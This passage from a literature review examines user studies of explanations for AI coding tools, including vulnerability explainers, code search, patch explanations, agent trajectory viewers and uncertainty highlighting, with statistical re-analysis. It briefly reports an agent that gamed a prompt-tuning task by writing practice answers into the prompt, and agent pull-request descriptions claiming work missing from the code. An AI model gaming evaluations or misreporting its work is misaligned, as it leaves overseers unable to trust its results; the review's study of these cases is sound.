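Only the rise in usability was statistically significant. Participants completed only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, or between two and three per person with each version, so their verdicts are weak evidence about either version. Accuracy depended more on which set of warnings participants saw (41% on one, 64% on the other) than on which explanations they saw. Johnson and colleagues rightly treat the result as uninformative, not as evidence that the versions are equally good.

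The result for fixes is more promising but uncertain. The odds of proposing a better fix were 2.6 times higher with the new version, but the 95% confidence interval (0.93 to 7.09) includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. The new explanations also contained a suggested fix, which participants may have repeated instead of working one out. That would still help a developer when the fix is right. But the researchers scored fixes only for real vulnerabilities, so the study does not show whether the new version also led people to change sound code after a false alarm.

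The plugin logged how 16 participants used the explanations in the new version. Twelve opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in total, and 11 jumped from a step to the code, 106 times in total. Only six opened the longer explanation, 12 times in total. Most participants therefore used the explanations to find their way around the code and seldom wanted more text, which fits the complaints about length at Microsoft.

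Average trust rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, participants said that their trust depended on their own reading of the code, and 20 of the 24 wanted the final judgement to remain with the developer. Such a small change in trust could be a good outcome, because a developer has less need to take a warning on trust if an explanation makes it easier to check.

Both versions in the main experiment had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than the analyser's ordinary message. The small Vul-RAG study is still the closest test of adding an explanation to a vulnerability detector's label.

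### Benefits measured without developers

Other work on explaining warnings has not yet been tested with developers. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) uses a language model to put analysers' warnings into plain language. It reports case studies, and a user study of undergraduates is planned. *From Detection to Prevention* (2026) describes a plugin that explains security-critical code before anyone has found a flaw in it, but reports only initial observations.

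Some papers report that explanations improve detection when they are given to another model. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* trained a detector on code together with generated explanations. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.2%, compared with 69.9% for one trained on code alone. Removing the explanations from the first detector's input after training lowered its score to 67.1%. The detector therefore relied on the text, but a developer might find it too long or too vague to use.

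*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) separates how well a model reviews code from what its review gives a developer. Language models reviewed programs, some of which contained planted bugs. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict made little difference to how many bugs the models caught. They accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs, compared with 1.0% when asked only for a verdict. Other models judged that the explanations identified the planted bug in nearly every correct rejection, so they could save a developer from searching for it. However, adding a fix to the verdict and explanation raised the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from 14.0% to 16.0%. The paper suggests a timed study to find out whether explanations and fixes would save developers more time than they would lose to the extra false alarms.

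### Code search with matched concepts

*XSearch* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest performance gain of any study in this section. Most neural code search tools turn the whole question and each piece of code into vectors (lists of numbers) and return the code whose vector is most similar to the question's. A result can score well because it shares a few prominent words with the question, even if it misses a requirement.

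XSearch instead splits the question into *K* concepts and compares each one with every relevant line of code. With *hₖ* as the vector for concept *k* and *eₗ* as the vector for line *l*, the score for question *q* and code *c* is

similarity(q, c) = (1/K) Σ over k of [ max over l of cos(hₖ, eₗ) ]

The cosine, cos, is higher when two vectors are more alike. Suppose a developer wants to merge two dictionaries and overwrite existing keys. Candidate A merges them but keeps the old values, while candidate B meets both requirements. If both score 0.9 for merging, but A scores 0.3 for overwriting and B scores 0.8, their overall scores are 0.60 and 0.85. XSearch highlights each concept and the matching lines, so the developer can see which requirement A fails to meet.

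This design makes it reasonable to claim fidelity for XSearch's explanations, because XSearch uses the matches it displays to calculate the score. The matches only partly explain the score, since the model computes each line's vector using the rest of the code as context. However, the paper's "faithfulness" test measures plausibility, because it compares XSearch's highlights and matches with labels that GPT-4o produced. The paper reports that a correct line is among the three best matches more than 88% of the time. A replacement test on the matched lines would have measured fidelity.

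For the user study, the researchers recruited 20 students and research staff from four universities and put ten in each group. Everyone completed 20 Python tasks, each with a question and five pieces of code, only one of which answered the question. The wrong answers were hard to dismiss because they were the top incorrect results from another search model.

| Measure | Code only | Code with explanations | p-value |
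|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 69.5% | 80.0% | 0.030 |
| Average total time | 2,863 seconds | 1,775 seconds | 0.019 |

The explained group was right on 160 of its 200 decisions, compared with 139 for the control group, and took about 89 seconds per task instead of 143. It was more accurate as well as faster, so it was not simply rushing. In interviews, control participants said they had often chosen code because it shared keywords with the question. The explanations may have helped by highlighting each requirement, which could prevent that mistake. The evidence for the time saving is slightly stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy, which would no longer be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the two outcomes (threshold 0.025).

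The baseline is less clear, because the paper's introduction describes a comparison with similarity scores alone, but its description of the study says that control participants saw only the code. If they saw only the code, they couldn't tell which candidate XSearch favoured, whereas participants given explanations could infer it from the highlights. Some of the benefit may therefore come from XSearch's prediction rather than its explanation. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 tasks XSearch alone would have answered correctly, so the study can't show whether participants followed it when it was wrong.

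The tasks also came from CodeSearchNet, the dataset collection the researchers used to train XSearch. On that collection's Python test set, XSearch had an average reciprocal rank of 0.72. This measure is 1 when the first correct result always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. On a dataset outside its training data, XSearch scored only 0.33. That was higher than the competing tools' scores, but developers searching code outside that data would probably see misleading matches more often than the participants did.

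### A reconstruction of XSearch's groups

Liu and colleagues also claim that explanations had a "leveling up" effect on programmers of intermediate experience, who did better with explanations than experts did without them. The paper doesn't report the sizes of these subgroups, but readers can work them out from its averages.

| Experience | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, explained | Time, control | Time, explained |
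|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 75.00% | 76.25% | 2,811.7 s | 2,162.3 s |
| Intermediate | 45.00% | 85.00% | 3,336.0 s | 1,300.0 s |
| Expert | 66.67% | 82.00% | 2,809.3 s | 1,560.6 s |
| Whole group | 69.50% | 80.00% | 2,863.4 s | 1,775.2 s |

With ten people in each group, only one combination of whole numbers reproduces the overall figures. The control group must have had six novices, one intermediate and three experts:

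accuracy = (6 × 75.00 + 1 × 45.00 + 3 × 66.67) / 10 = 69.5%

time = (6 × 2,811.7 + 1 × 3,336.0 + 3 × 2,809.3) / 10 = 2,863.4 seconds

The explained group must have had four novices, one intermediate and five experts:

accuracy = (4 × 76.25 + 1 × 85.00 + 5 × 82.00) / 10 = 80.0%

time = (4 × 2,162.3 + 1 × 1,300.0 + 5 × 1,560.6) / 10 = 1,775.2 seconds

This is a reconstruction, but it matches both the accuracy and the time figures. If it is right, the 40-point gain for intermediates compares one person with another, and the two may have differed in skill, effort or luck. Without them, the accuracy gap between the groups falls from 10.5 points to 7.2.

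The reconstruction also conflicts with the paper's description of the groups as ten matched pairs with the same demographic distribution. The researchers may have matched people on other characteristics or defined experience differently for this table. To see whether the extra experts explain the result, the explained group's scores can be reweighted to the control group's mix of experience:

accuracy = (6 × 76.25 + 1 × 85.00 + 3 × 82.00) / 10 ≈ 78.9%

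time = (6 × 2,162.3 + 1 × 1,300.0 + 3 × 1,560.6) / 10 ≈ 1,896 seconds

The gain in accuracy shrinks from 10.5 points to about 9.4, and the time saving from 38% to about 34%. Reweighting the control group to match the explained group's mix of experience instead raises the accuracy gain to 12.2 points and leaves the time saving at 38%. So the imbalance in experience does not explain the overall benefit. The size of that benefit is uncertain because each group had only ten people. The experience labels also may not reflect skill, since the experts in the control group were less accurate than the novices.

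## Results for program repair and coding agents

A wrong patch can pass every test, so developers still have to judge the patches that repair tools produce. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation improves that judgement. Coding agents complicate the question because they take many steps before they deliver code. Most of the agent studies here test tools for reading the record of those steps, and none measures whether the record helps people review the code.

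### Explaining a patch by its debugging steps

Kang and colleagues built AutoSD, which makes a language model imitate the way programmers debug by hand. The model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, receives the faulty code, a failing test and the error message. It then goes through a cycle of four steps, up to three times:

1. **Hypothesis:** The model states what might be wrong and predicts what an experiment would show.
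2. **Experiment:** It writes a debugger command that prints a value at a certain line, or a small edit followed by a test run.
3. **Observation:** Ordinary software runs the experiment and returns the real result.
4. **Conclusion:** The model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.

The model then writes a patch, and the developer can read the steps as an explanation of it. In one case, the patch only converted some text to lower case, which looks arbitrary by itself. The explanation included an experiment that found the header "Chunked", with a capital C, in the running program.

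AutoSD's explanations are more likely to be faithful than a rationale written after the patch, because the model writes the patch with the debugging steps in its prompt. When Kang and colleagues let the model invent the observations, the share of runs that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. Real observations therefore improve the patches on average, but a particular patch may still have little to do with its explanation. AutoSD also removes rejected hypotheses from the prompt before the model writes the patch, although the developer may still see them.

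In the user study, 14 students and six professionals each judged six Python patches. They saw explanations for three, chosen at random. For the other three, the prediction-only baseline, they saw only the code, the failing test and the patch. Half the patches were for real bugs and half for bugs the researchers had planted in short exercises. Every patch made the failing test pass, but two of each person's six were wrong.

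Accuracy was higher with explanations for seven of the 12 patches, lower for two and unchanged for three. The time people took did not differ significantly for any patch.

These comparisons are weak because only about five people judged each patch in each condition, so one person can change a patch's accuracy by 20 points. Even if all five people with an explanation were right and only two of the five without one were, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.17. A sign test on the nine patches where accuracy changed gives 0.18. Kang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose for five of the six real bugs, but the p-value for that is 0.22. A mixed-effects model of all 120 judgements would have made better use of the data.

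On one exercise, ARHE105, participants were less accurate with AutoSD's explanation, and those who answered incorrectly had accepted its reasoning without much scrutiny. A sequence of hypotheses and experiments looks rigorous, which may have discouraged them from checking it. Accuracy also fell on one real bug, BIP003, but there the explanation made people more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. Developers at work could look for that information, so the lower score may exaggerate the harm.

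For another real bug, BIP002, a bad explanation seems to have helped participants. AutoSD tried to inspect a line that the test never ran, got no result and began to attribute the failure to the test. The patch was wrong. Only 16% of participants liked the explanation, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately than those who did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that the poor reasoning made people rightly suspicious. If so, a tool that rewrites every explanation to sound convincing could remove a useful warning.

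More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, compared with one of the six professionals. Ten of the 14 students missed the explanations when they were absent. Some used them to decide where to look first, while others judged the patch themselves and then compared their reasoning with AutoSD's. Half of the professionals agreed that explanations would be important in a repair tool, but professionals found AutoSD's too wordy and wanted a link to the program's specification. They said that without this link they would have to verify the reasoning themselves. Six professionals are too few to establish a difference between the groups, but the results are a reason not to assume that professionals will like a tool that students like.

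### Later studies of explained patches

*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents iFix, a newer tool that shows what the program does under each patch instead of giving written reasoning. It is for the common case where a repair tool produces many patches that pass the tests. iFix runs the faulty program and several patched versions, then lists the values of relevant variables side by side and colours the differences. In one example, a variance is negative in the faulty program and positive under every patch, which helps the developer discover that a multiplication caused an integer overflow.

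Twenty students and eight professionals each worked on three of four real Java bugs, using a different method for each. They used iFix, inspected the full list of patches by hand, or used InPaFer, an existing tool that narrows the list based on the user's answers to questions about the program's correct behaviour. Every list contained a correct patch, and participants had 20 minutes to find it. Seven people tried each bug with each method, and the researchers did not reveal which tool was theirs.

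| Measure | iFix | InPaFer | Inspection by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct patch | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Average time | 7.5 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| Felt confident in the chosen patch | 21 of 28 | 10 of 28 | 7 of 28 |

People were significantly faster with iFix than with InPaFer or inspection by hand. They also made significantly more correct choices with iFix than by hand (exact McNemar test, p = 0.008), but the gain over InPaFer was not significant (p = 0.5).

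The study can't show how much the runtime values contributed, because iFix also groups similar patches and shows a short list first. In the survey, 22 participants agreed that the values helped and 20 agreed that the short list did. Twenty-seven of the 28 never opened the debugger while using iFix, which suggests that the values replaced work they would otherwise have done. The values describe the program, not the repair model's reasons for writing the patch, so these results are evidence for explaining the code rather than the model.

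Participants also never saw a list in which every patch was wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one wrong patch that passed the tests cut developers' success rate by 65%, compared with having no patch. A follow-up should include such lists and measure how often participants reject every patch.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements about what must be true at some point in a program. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit. Judging assertions differs from choosing a patch, so the contrast with iFix does not prove that runtime values work better than text.

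People seem to prefer patches they can understand. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two patches for each of four vulnerabilities. Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that made clear how they removed the flaw. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a human had written one of the two, and some people switched to that one. The experiment did not vary the explanations, so it cannot estimate their effect. It does show that a study of explained patches should describe the author of every patch in the same way.

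Some newer work evaluates bug explanations without involving developers. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) generates explanations that can be run as tests, and measures how well they filter out an agent's incorrect patches.

### What changes with a coding agent

A patch is often a few lines long, but the trajectory of the agent that wrote it can be very long. *Graphectory Viewer*, introduced below, covers almost 4,000 runs by two agents, and their trajectories average about 36,000 lines. That is too much to read to check one change, so developers need an explanation of the trajectory itself.

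A display that accurately copies the agent's commands and their results is faithful to what happened, but a summary can leave out the decisive step.

Researchers test whether people can answer questions about an agent's run or find where it went wrong. They usually compare a tool with the raw log or a plain viewer, which presents much the same information in a different form. Joshi's study of failed agent runs differs because its tool also diagnosed the failure.

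### Finding bugs in an agent

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the idea of a debugger to coding agents. It shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and the user can open the full text. The tool also records every change to the code as it happens. Developers can pause a running agent, edit a prompt or a tool's output and let it continue.

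The researchers divided twelve computer science students, half of them doctoral candidates, into two groups with similar backgrounds. One group used AgentStepper, and the other read the raw logs in a code editor. Both groups examined finished runs, so the study mainly tests AgentStepper's display and not the ability to pause and change an agent.

In the first task, participants answered 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck repeating the same edit. In the other two, they had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's own program. One bug stopped RepairAgent, a program-repair agent, from applying its changes to the code. The other stopped ExecutionAgent, which builds projects and runs their tests, from connecting to the container it was supposed to work in.

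| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median comprehension score | 64% | 67% |
| Found the bug in RepairAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug in ExecutionAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean frustration (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The abstract reports the comprehension scores as means, but the results section reports them as medians. Either way, a three-point difference between groups of six is no evidence of better understanding. Scores varied widely, and people who knew more about agents generally did better whichever tool they used.

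The difference in bugs found is much larger, with 6 of 10 attempts succeeding in the AgentStepper group and 2 of 12 in the comparison group. The AgentStepper group has only five people here because the researchers excluded one who had worked with both agents before. That person would probably have done well, so the exclusion is unlikely to have favoured the tool.

Hutter and Pradel report that the difference is statistically significant for both bug tasks, using a Mann–Whitney test. The published counts do not support this. For each task, four of 11 people found the bug. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide those four successes between the groups that are no more likely than the observed one. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k people from n,

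p = [C(5,3) × C(6,1) + C(5,4) × C(6,0) + C(5,0) × C(6,4)] / C(11,4)

p = (60 + 5 + 15) / 330 ≈ 0.24

The Mann–Whitney test, which relies on an approximation here, gives a p-value of about 0.16 for each task. Pooling the two tasks gives about 0.04 with the same test and about 0.07 with Fisher's test. Pooling may explain the paper's claim, but it treats each person's two attempts as independent. A gap of 43 points would matter in practice, and AgentStepper may well help people find such bugs, but this study is too small to establish that it does.

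The workload results are also less certain than the averages suggest. Participants rated five kinds of workload after each of three tasks, giving 15 comparisons. Only three were significant, even without correction for multiple tests, and only one of those concerned frustration. But people using AgentStepper reported a lower workload in every comparison, so they probably found the work more pleasant.

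The RepairAgent bug suggests why a better display could help. The tool that should have changed the code returned a success message, so a reader of the log had little reason to doubt that the edit had been made. AgentStepper's record of code changes showed that the files had not changed. With that record, a developer can check whether a reported edit was made, which a clearer summary of the success message would not allow.

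### Other trajectory viewers

Several other tools show an agent's trajectory as a diagram or a set of organised panels. VibeTrace (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *From Watching to Steering*) draws a run as a tree and lets the user restart the agent from an earlier step. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and use of time in separate views. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) draws a graph whose colours distinguish phases such as finding the bug, patching it and validating the patch. In all three studies, participants used both the new tool and an existing one.

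| Tool | Participants | Existing tool | Accuracy, new against existing | Time, new against existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | The log display of OpenCode, a coding agent | 95% against 76% | 44 against 100 seconds per question |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the Hermes agent | 93% against 80% | 90 against 145 seconds per question |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | A command-line viewer | 21 of 25 against 2 of 25 | Three people finished within ten minutes, against none |

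The VibeTrace result is the most convincing of the three. Participants had experience with coding agents, and the ten excerpts came from real coding sessions. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with VibeTrace and five with the log, and the researchers swapped the two sets between groups. The differences in accuracy (p < 0.01) and time (p < 0.001) were both significant. However, the researchers wrote only one question for each excerpt, so the result may depend on which questions they chose.

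Zhao and colleagues balanced the order of the tools and the runs that people saw with each. They tested the differences using one score per person and tool, so repeated answers weren't treated as independent. Both differences were significant (p = 0.023 for time and 0.031 for accuracy), but one person's score of 50% with the dashboard lowered its average from about 84% to 80%. The quiz included directions to the relevant information, so it measures how easily people can look up a fact more than how well they can investigate a run.

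The runs in the AgentGUI study were research tasks, not software repair. In one, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions but broke the rules by writing the practice answers into it. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. Someone supervising an agent needs to notice this kind of behaviour without a question pointing to it. The study reports accuracy by type of question, which does not measure how many people would have noticed the behaviour on their own.

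The evidence for Graphectory Viewer is much weaker, despite the larger gap. All five participants used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped them with the new tool. Even if all five improved, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The tasks also suited the tool. Participants had to search 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. A short script could find both, and a developer could not use either to judge whether the agent's patch is right. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the order was fixed and that the tasks may favour visual search.

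TraceView, a tool for labelling and displaying the runs of repair agents, has been evaluated only through user ratings. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed five researchers who had tried it. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, but the study had no raw-log condition and measured neither speed nor accuracy. Ratings of whether people could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. The survey produced useful design suggestions, such as replacing labels like "T0" with short summaries, but it is not evidence that TraceView improves anyone's work.

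These studies mostly use questions whose answers are in the record, but diagnosing a real failure also requires deciding which events matter. In a separate session with VibeTrace, one user saw three errors marked in red. The first, a temporary limit on web searches, had done no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files. The user learned this from the summary at the end of the run, not by tracing the steps. Such a summary saves time when it is correct, but a test of the viewer should also include incorrect summaries.

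### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

AgentStepper is for developers who build agents and want to know why a run failed so that they can improve the agent. TraceView and Graphectory Viewer mainly serve people who study or develop agents. A developer who reviews an agent's pull request has to decide whether to merge the code. Understanding the run is not enough for that decision, because the agent may have reached a good patch clumsily or a bad one through sensible steps. The code review experiment by Gao and colleagues does not address this decision either, because its model reviewed code instead of writing it.

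*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% required more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones. When asked what would be sufficient for approval, 55% chose reasoning through critical cases themselves if the author was an AI, compared with 29% if the author was human. Respondents also relied less on test coverage for AI-written code. These are self-reported habits, and reviewers may behave differently when they are busy.

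An agent's trajectory could supply some of this evidence. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared what reviewers need to know with what a trajectory contains. A trajectory directly records which model wrote the code and what prompt it was given. It contains partial answers to most other questions, such as which alternatives the agent abandoned and whether it looked at the other code that calls an edited function. It cannot show which colleague has the expertise to review the change.

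Estes and colleagues propose a short summary beside the code changes, in which every item cites a step in the agent's trajectory. The summary would separate what the agent claimed from what its tools returned, and show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote. This matters because agents' descriptions can be wrong. In a study of 23,247 agent-written pull requests that the paper cites, the most common mismatch between description and code was that the description included work missing from the code.

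So far, the evidence that trajectories help reviewers comes from AI reviewers. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tested them on 339 agent-written implementations, with 882 synthetic review comments as the reference. On average, the AI reviewers found 25.9% of the reference problems with the full trajectory and 23.0% without it. The gain appeared in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review system. People read more slowly than models and may benefit from different information, so this result is weak evidence about human reviewers.

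The evidence on whether explanations help developers is indirect. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were more structured. The study was observational, and the pull requests with better-structured descriptions may also have had easier changes or better code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as human or AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Explanations would therefore be most valuable for complex changes, although they are also hardest to check in those cases.

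Showing code reviewers extra material can slow them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial, in real code review, of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested patches. In late 2024, reviewers who could see the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. When the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's authors, review time no longer increased. The trial did not test explanations, but a trajectory summary could add to reviewers' work in the same way.

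Estes and colleagues plan a suitable experiment in which reviewers of real agent-written pull requests will see the code changes alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted summary. The main outcome will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. The researchers will also measure comprehension, review time and whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy.

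## Where technical scores and measured usefulness differ

Few studies measure both an explanation's fidelity to the model and its usefulness to developers. The closest is an experiment on code completion, in which programmers worked faster with highlights based on other people's edits than with highlights taken directly from the model's probabilities.

### Highlights on uncertain code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three Python tasks. Each task came with a completion by OpenAI's Codex that contained errors, and the programmers had ten minutes to correct each one. Everyone did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of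 the tasks and which highlights went with which task.

The low-probability highlights show how likely Codex was to write each token, and they have the highest possible fidelity to those probabilities, apart from a bug that affected five tokens. The edit highlights are based on corrections that nine other programmers had made earlier to the same completions. Six programmers corrected each task, and the researchers highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed. These highlights would have been the same if a person had written the code, so they contain no information about Codex.

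The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code in total, 205 characters for low probability and 203 for likely edits, but the amounts differed in individual tasks. In a base 7 conversion task, Codex's code added an extra "0" to every result. The edit highlights marked only that "0", while the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`. In another task, the low-probability highlights did not mark the word `end`, which is not valid Python there. A model gives a token low probability whenever there are several reasonable options, such as when naming a variable, so a low probability is often unrelated to an error.

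| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with low-probability highlights (p = 0.003). Compared with no highlights, programmers using edit highlights added significantly fewer characters, but their speed advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145). Low-probability highlights had no significant benefit over showing the completion alone.

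### Separating the highlight from the choice of tokens

Programmers might have edited the highlighted tokens anyway, so Vasconcelos and colleagues compared how often the same tokens went unedited with and without highlights.

| Tokens | Survived when highlighted | Survived without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be edited | 35.3% | 53.5% |
| Low probability | 73.9% | 76.8% |

The right-hand column shows how well each method chose its tokens. When no highlights were shown, programmers changed 46.5% of the tokens chosen by the method in the first row, 23.2% of those chosen by the method in the second, and 20.7% of all tokens. A low probability was therefore almost no help in identifying which tokens would need editing. A task-specific metric, such as the share of highlighted tokens that programmers go on to change, would have predicted which highlights helped, while fidelity would have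 predicted the opposite.

Each row shows the effect of the highlighting itself. Highlighting lowered survival by 18.2 percentage points for the tokens likely to be edited but by only 2.9 points for the low-probability tokens, so the programmers did not simply edit whatever was coloured. One described the low-probability highlights as noise and ignored them.

The other published rates show how much of the pattern comes from highlighting. When programmers saw edit highlights, 35.3% of the highlighted tokens survived, 87.1% of the others and 75.3% overall. Without highlights, 79.3% survived overall. This gives

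share of tokens highlighted = (87.1 − 75.3) / (87.1 − 35.3) ≈ 23%

survival of the other tokens without highlights = (79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) / 0.77 ≈ 87%

The gap between the two groups of tokens would therefore have been about 33 points without highlighting, and highlighting widened it to about 52. These figures are approximate because the mix of tasks differed slightly between conditions. The survival comparison was also exploratory, and it counts all edits, correct or not.

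### The limits of the completion experiment

The edit highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, so they show what a very good predictor could do. A real tool has to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu work on this harder problem by estimating how likely each line or token of generated code is to need changes. The highlights were also less accurate than they looked. At least two-thirds of the original programmers had changed each highlighted token, but new programmers who saw no highlights changed fewer than half of these tokens. The time limit may explain part of that difference, and six people are a small sample to base a prediction on.

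If programmers never notice a certain kind of mistake, they never edit it, so a predictor trained on their edits never highlights it. The predictor may also highlight a variable name just because many people would have chosen another.

The ten-minute limit makes the average times hard to interpret because an unfinished task counted as ten minutes, however long it would have taken. About 70% of the 30 programmers ran out of time with either no highlights or low-probability highlights, compared with 44% with edit highlights, so the averages probably understate the benefit of edit highlights. The limit also lowered the test scores. On two of the three tasks, everyone who finished in time passed every test.

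Highlights also can't mark missing code, and better predictions would not fix this. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one special case. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted this incomplete fix, compared with three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of 11 with none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made the mistake more likely, but several participants said in interviews that they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that code was correct.

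Codex is long out of date, but tools still display token probabilities. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool that colours each generated token by its probability and lets users replace it with an alternative. The paper describes how the tool could support debugging but reports no study with developers.

### HiLDe: adding alternatives and explanations

*HiLDe* starts with the model's uncertainty and then adjusts it to suit the developer. The usual measure of uncertainty at one point in the code is entropy:

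H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token *v* the model could write next, and *p(v)* is the probability of *v*. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. In pilot tests, highlighting by entropy alone marked so much code that users felt overwhelmed. It also missed popular but insecure function calls, because the model gave them high probability.

HiLDe therefore uses a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, to estimate how much each alternative would change the program's behaviour. It weights important choices above trivial ones such as names, so only a few highlights remain. These highlights reflect the first model's uncertainty less exactly, but they point to decisions that a developer may want to make. Selecting a highlight opens a list of alternatives, each with a short explanation of how it differs from the original.

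Eighteen people took part in the user study, 16 of them students. Each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with the baseline, which offered up to five complete alternatives from the same model. The researchers chose Python and C tasks where the model tended to write insecure code. They asked participants to write code they would be comfortable publishing, but did not tell them to focus on security.

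| Measure (average) | Baseline | HiLDe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the submitted code | 3.89 | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| Time before accepting a completion | 36 seconds | 76 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Time per task | 396 seconds | 515 seconds | 0.053 |
| Confidence in the solution (rating) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Trust in AI-generated code (rating) | 3.72 | 3.39 | 0.02 |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe than with the baseline. They made 42 deliberate security repairs across both tools, 71% of them with HiLDe. One participant noticed a highlight on `scanf`, a C function that can read more input than the program has room for, and switched to the safer `fgets` after reading the explanation. Another, using the baseline, vaguely remembered that `scanf` might be insecure but accepted it.

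HiLDe did not help with every flaw. No HiLDe users protected their code against symbolic links, which can make a path inside a permitted folder lead outside it. One person using the baseline did so after checking the documentation.

Neither a survey nor basic tests would have revealed the benefit. Participants rated the two assistants similarly for control, workload and the helpfulness of the alternatives, and they passed the basic tests in 70 of the 72 tasks. The paper's text reports higher trust with HiLDe, but its averages show lower trust. If the averages are right, people wrote safer code while trusting AI-generated code less, which is reasonable when a tool keeps showing them that the model's first choice was not the best one.

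Some of the gain may come from better options rather than from the highlights or explanations. In the password task, for example, the baseline offered only a weak way to protect stored passwords, while HiLDe also listed stronger ones. The explanations describe the alternatives, not the model's reasons for its first choice, so their fidelity to the model hardly matters here. The researchers had also tuned HiLDe's prompt slightly towards security, and the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. Participants took about two minutes longer per task with HiLDe, and several said they would prefer the baseline for quick answers.

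### Opinions in place of fidelity and usefulness

Other studies ask people to rate explanations and treat the ratings as evidence of usefulness or even fidelity. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) does this with CodeQ, a method that looks for the smallest set of input tokens that still leads the model to write a given token. CodeQ starts with no input and repeatedly adds the token that most raises the probability of the model's choice. It then sorts the selected tokens into categories such as loops, conditions and punctuation, and combines results across thousands of predictions. The combined results showed that one small model relied much more on general syntax than on loops or conditions.

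The survey's 37 participants, all students or researchers, looked at ten outputs, eight of them wrong, and at CodeQ's explanations. About 89% agreed that CodeQ could be useful for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose), and 56% that it could be useful for debugging one, though none of them used it for either task. They agreed with only 53.6% of the explanations for code completion and 62% of those for test generation.

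Before seeing the explanations, participants had marked the tokens that they thought were responsible for some of the outputs. Khati and colleagues compared these with CodeQ's tokens using the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets *A* and *B* is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average similarity between the tokens participants marked and those CodeQ selected was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. For example, if a participant marks five tokens, CodeQ selects ten and they share one, the similarity is 1/14, or about 0.07.

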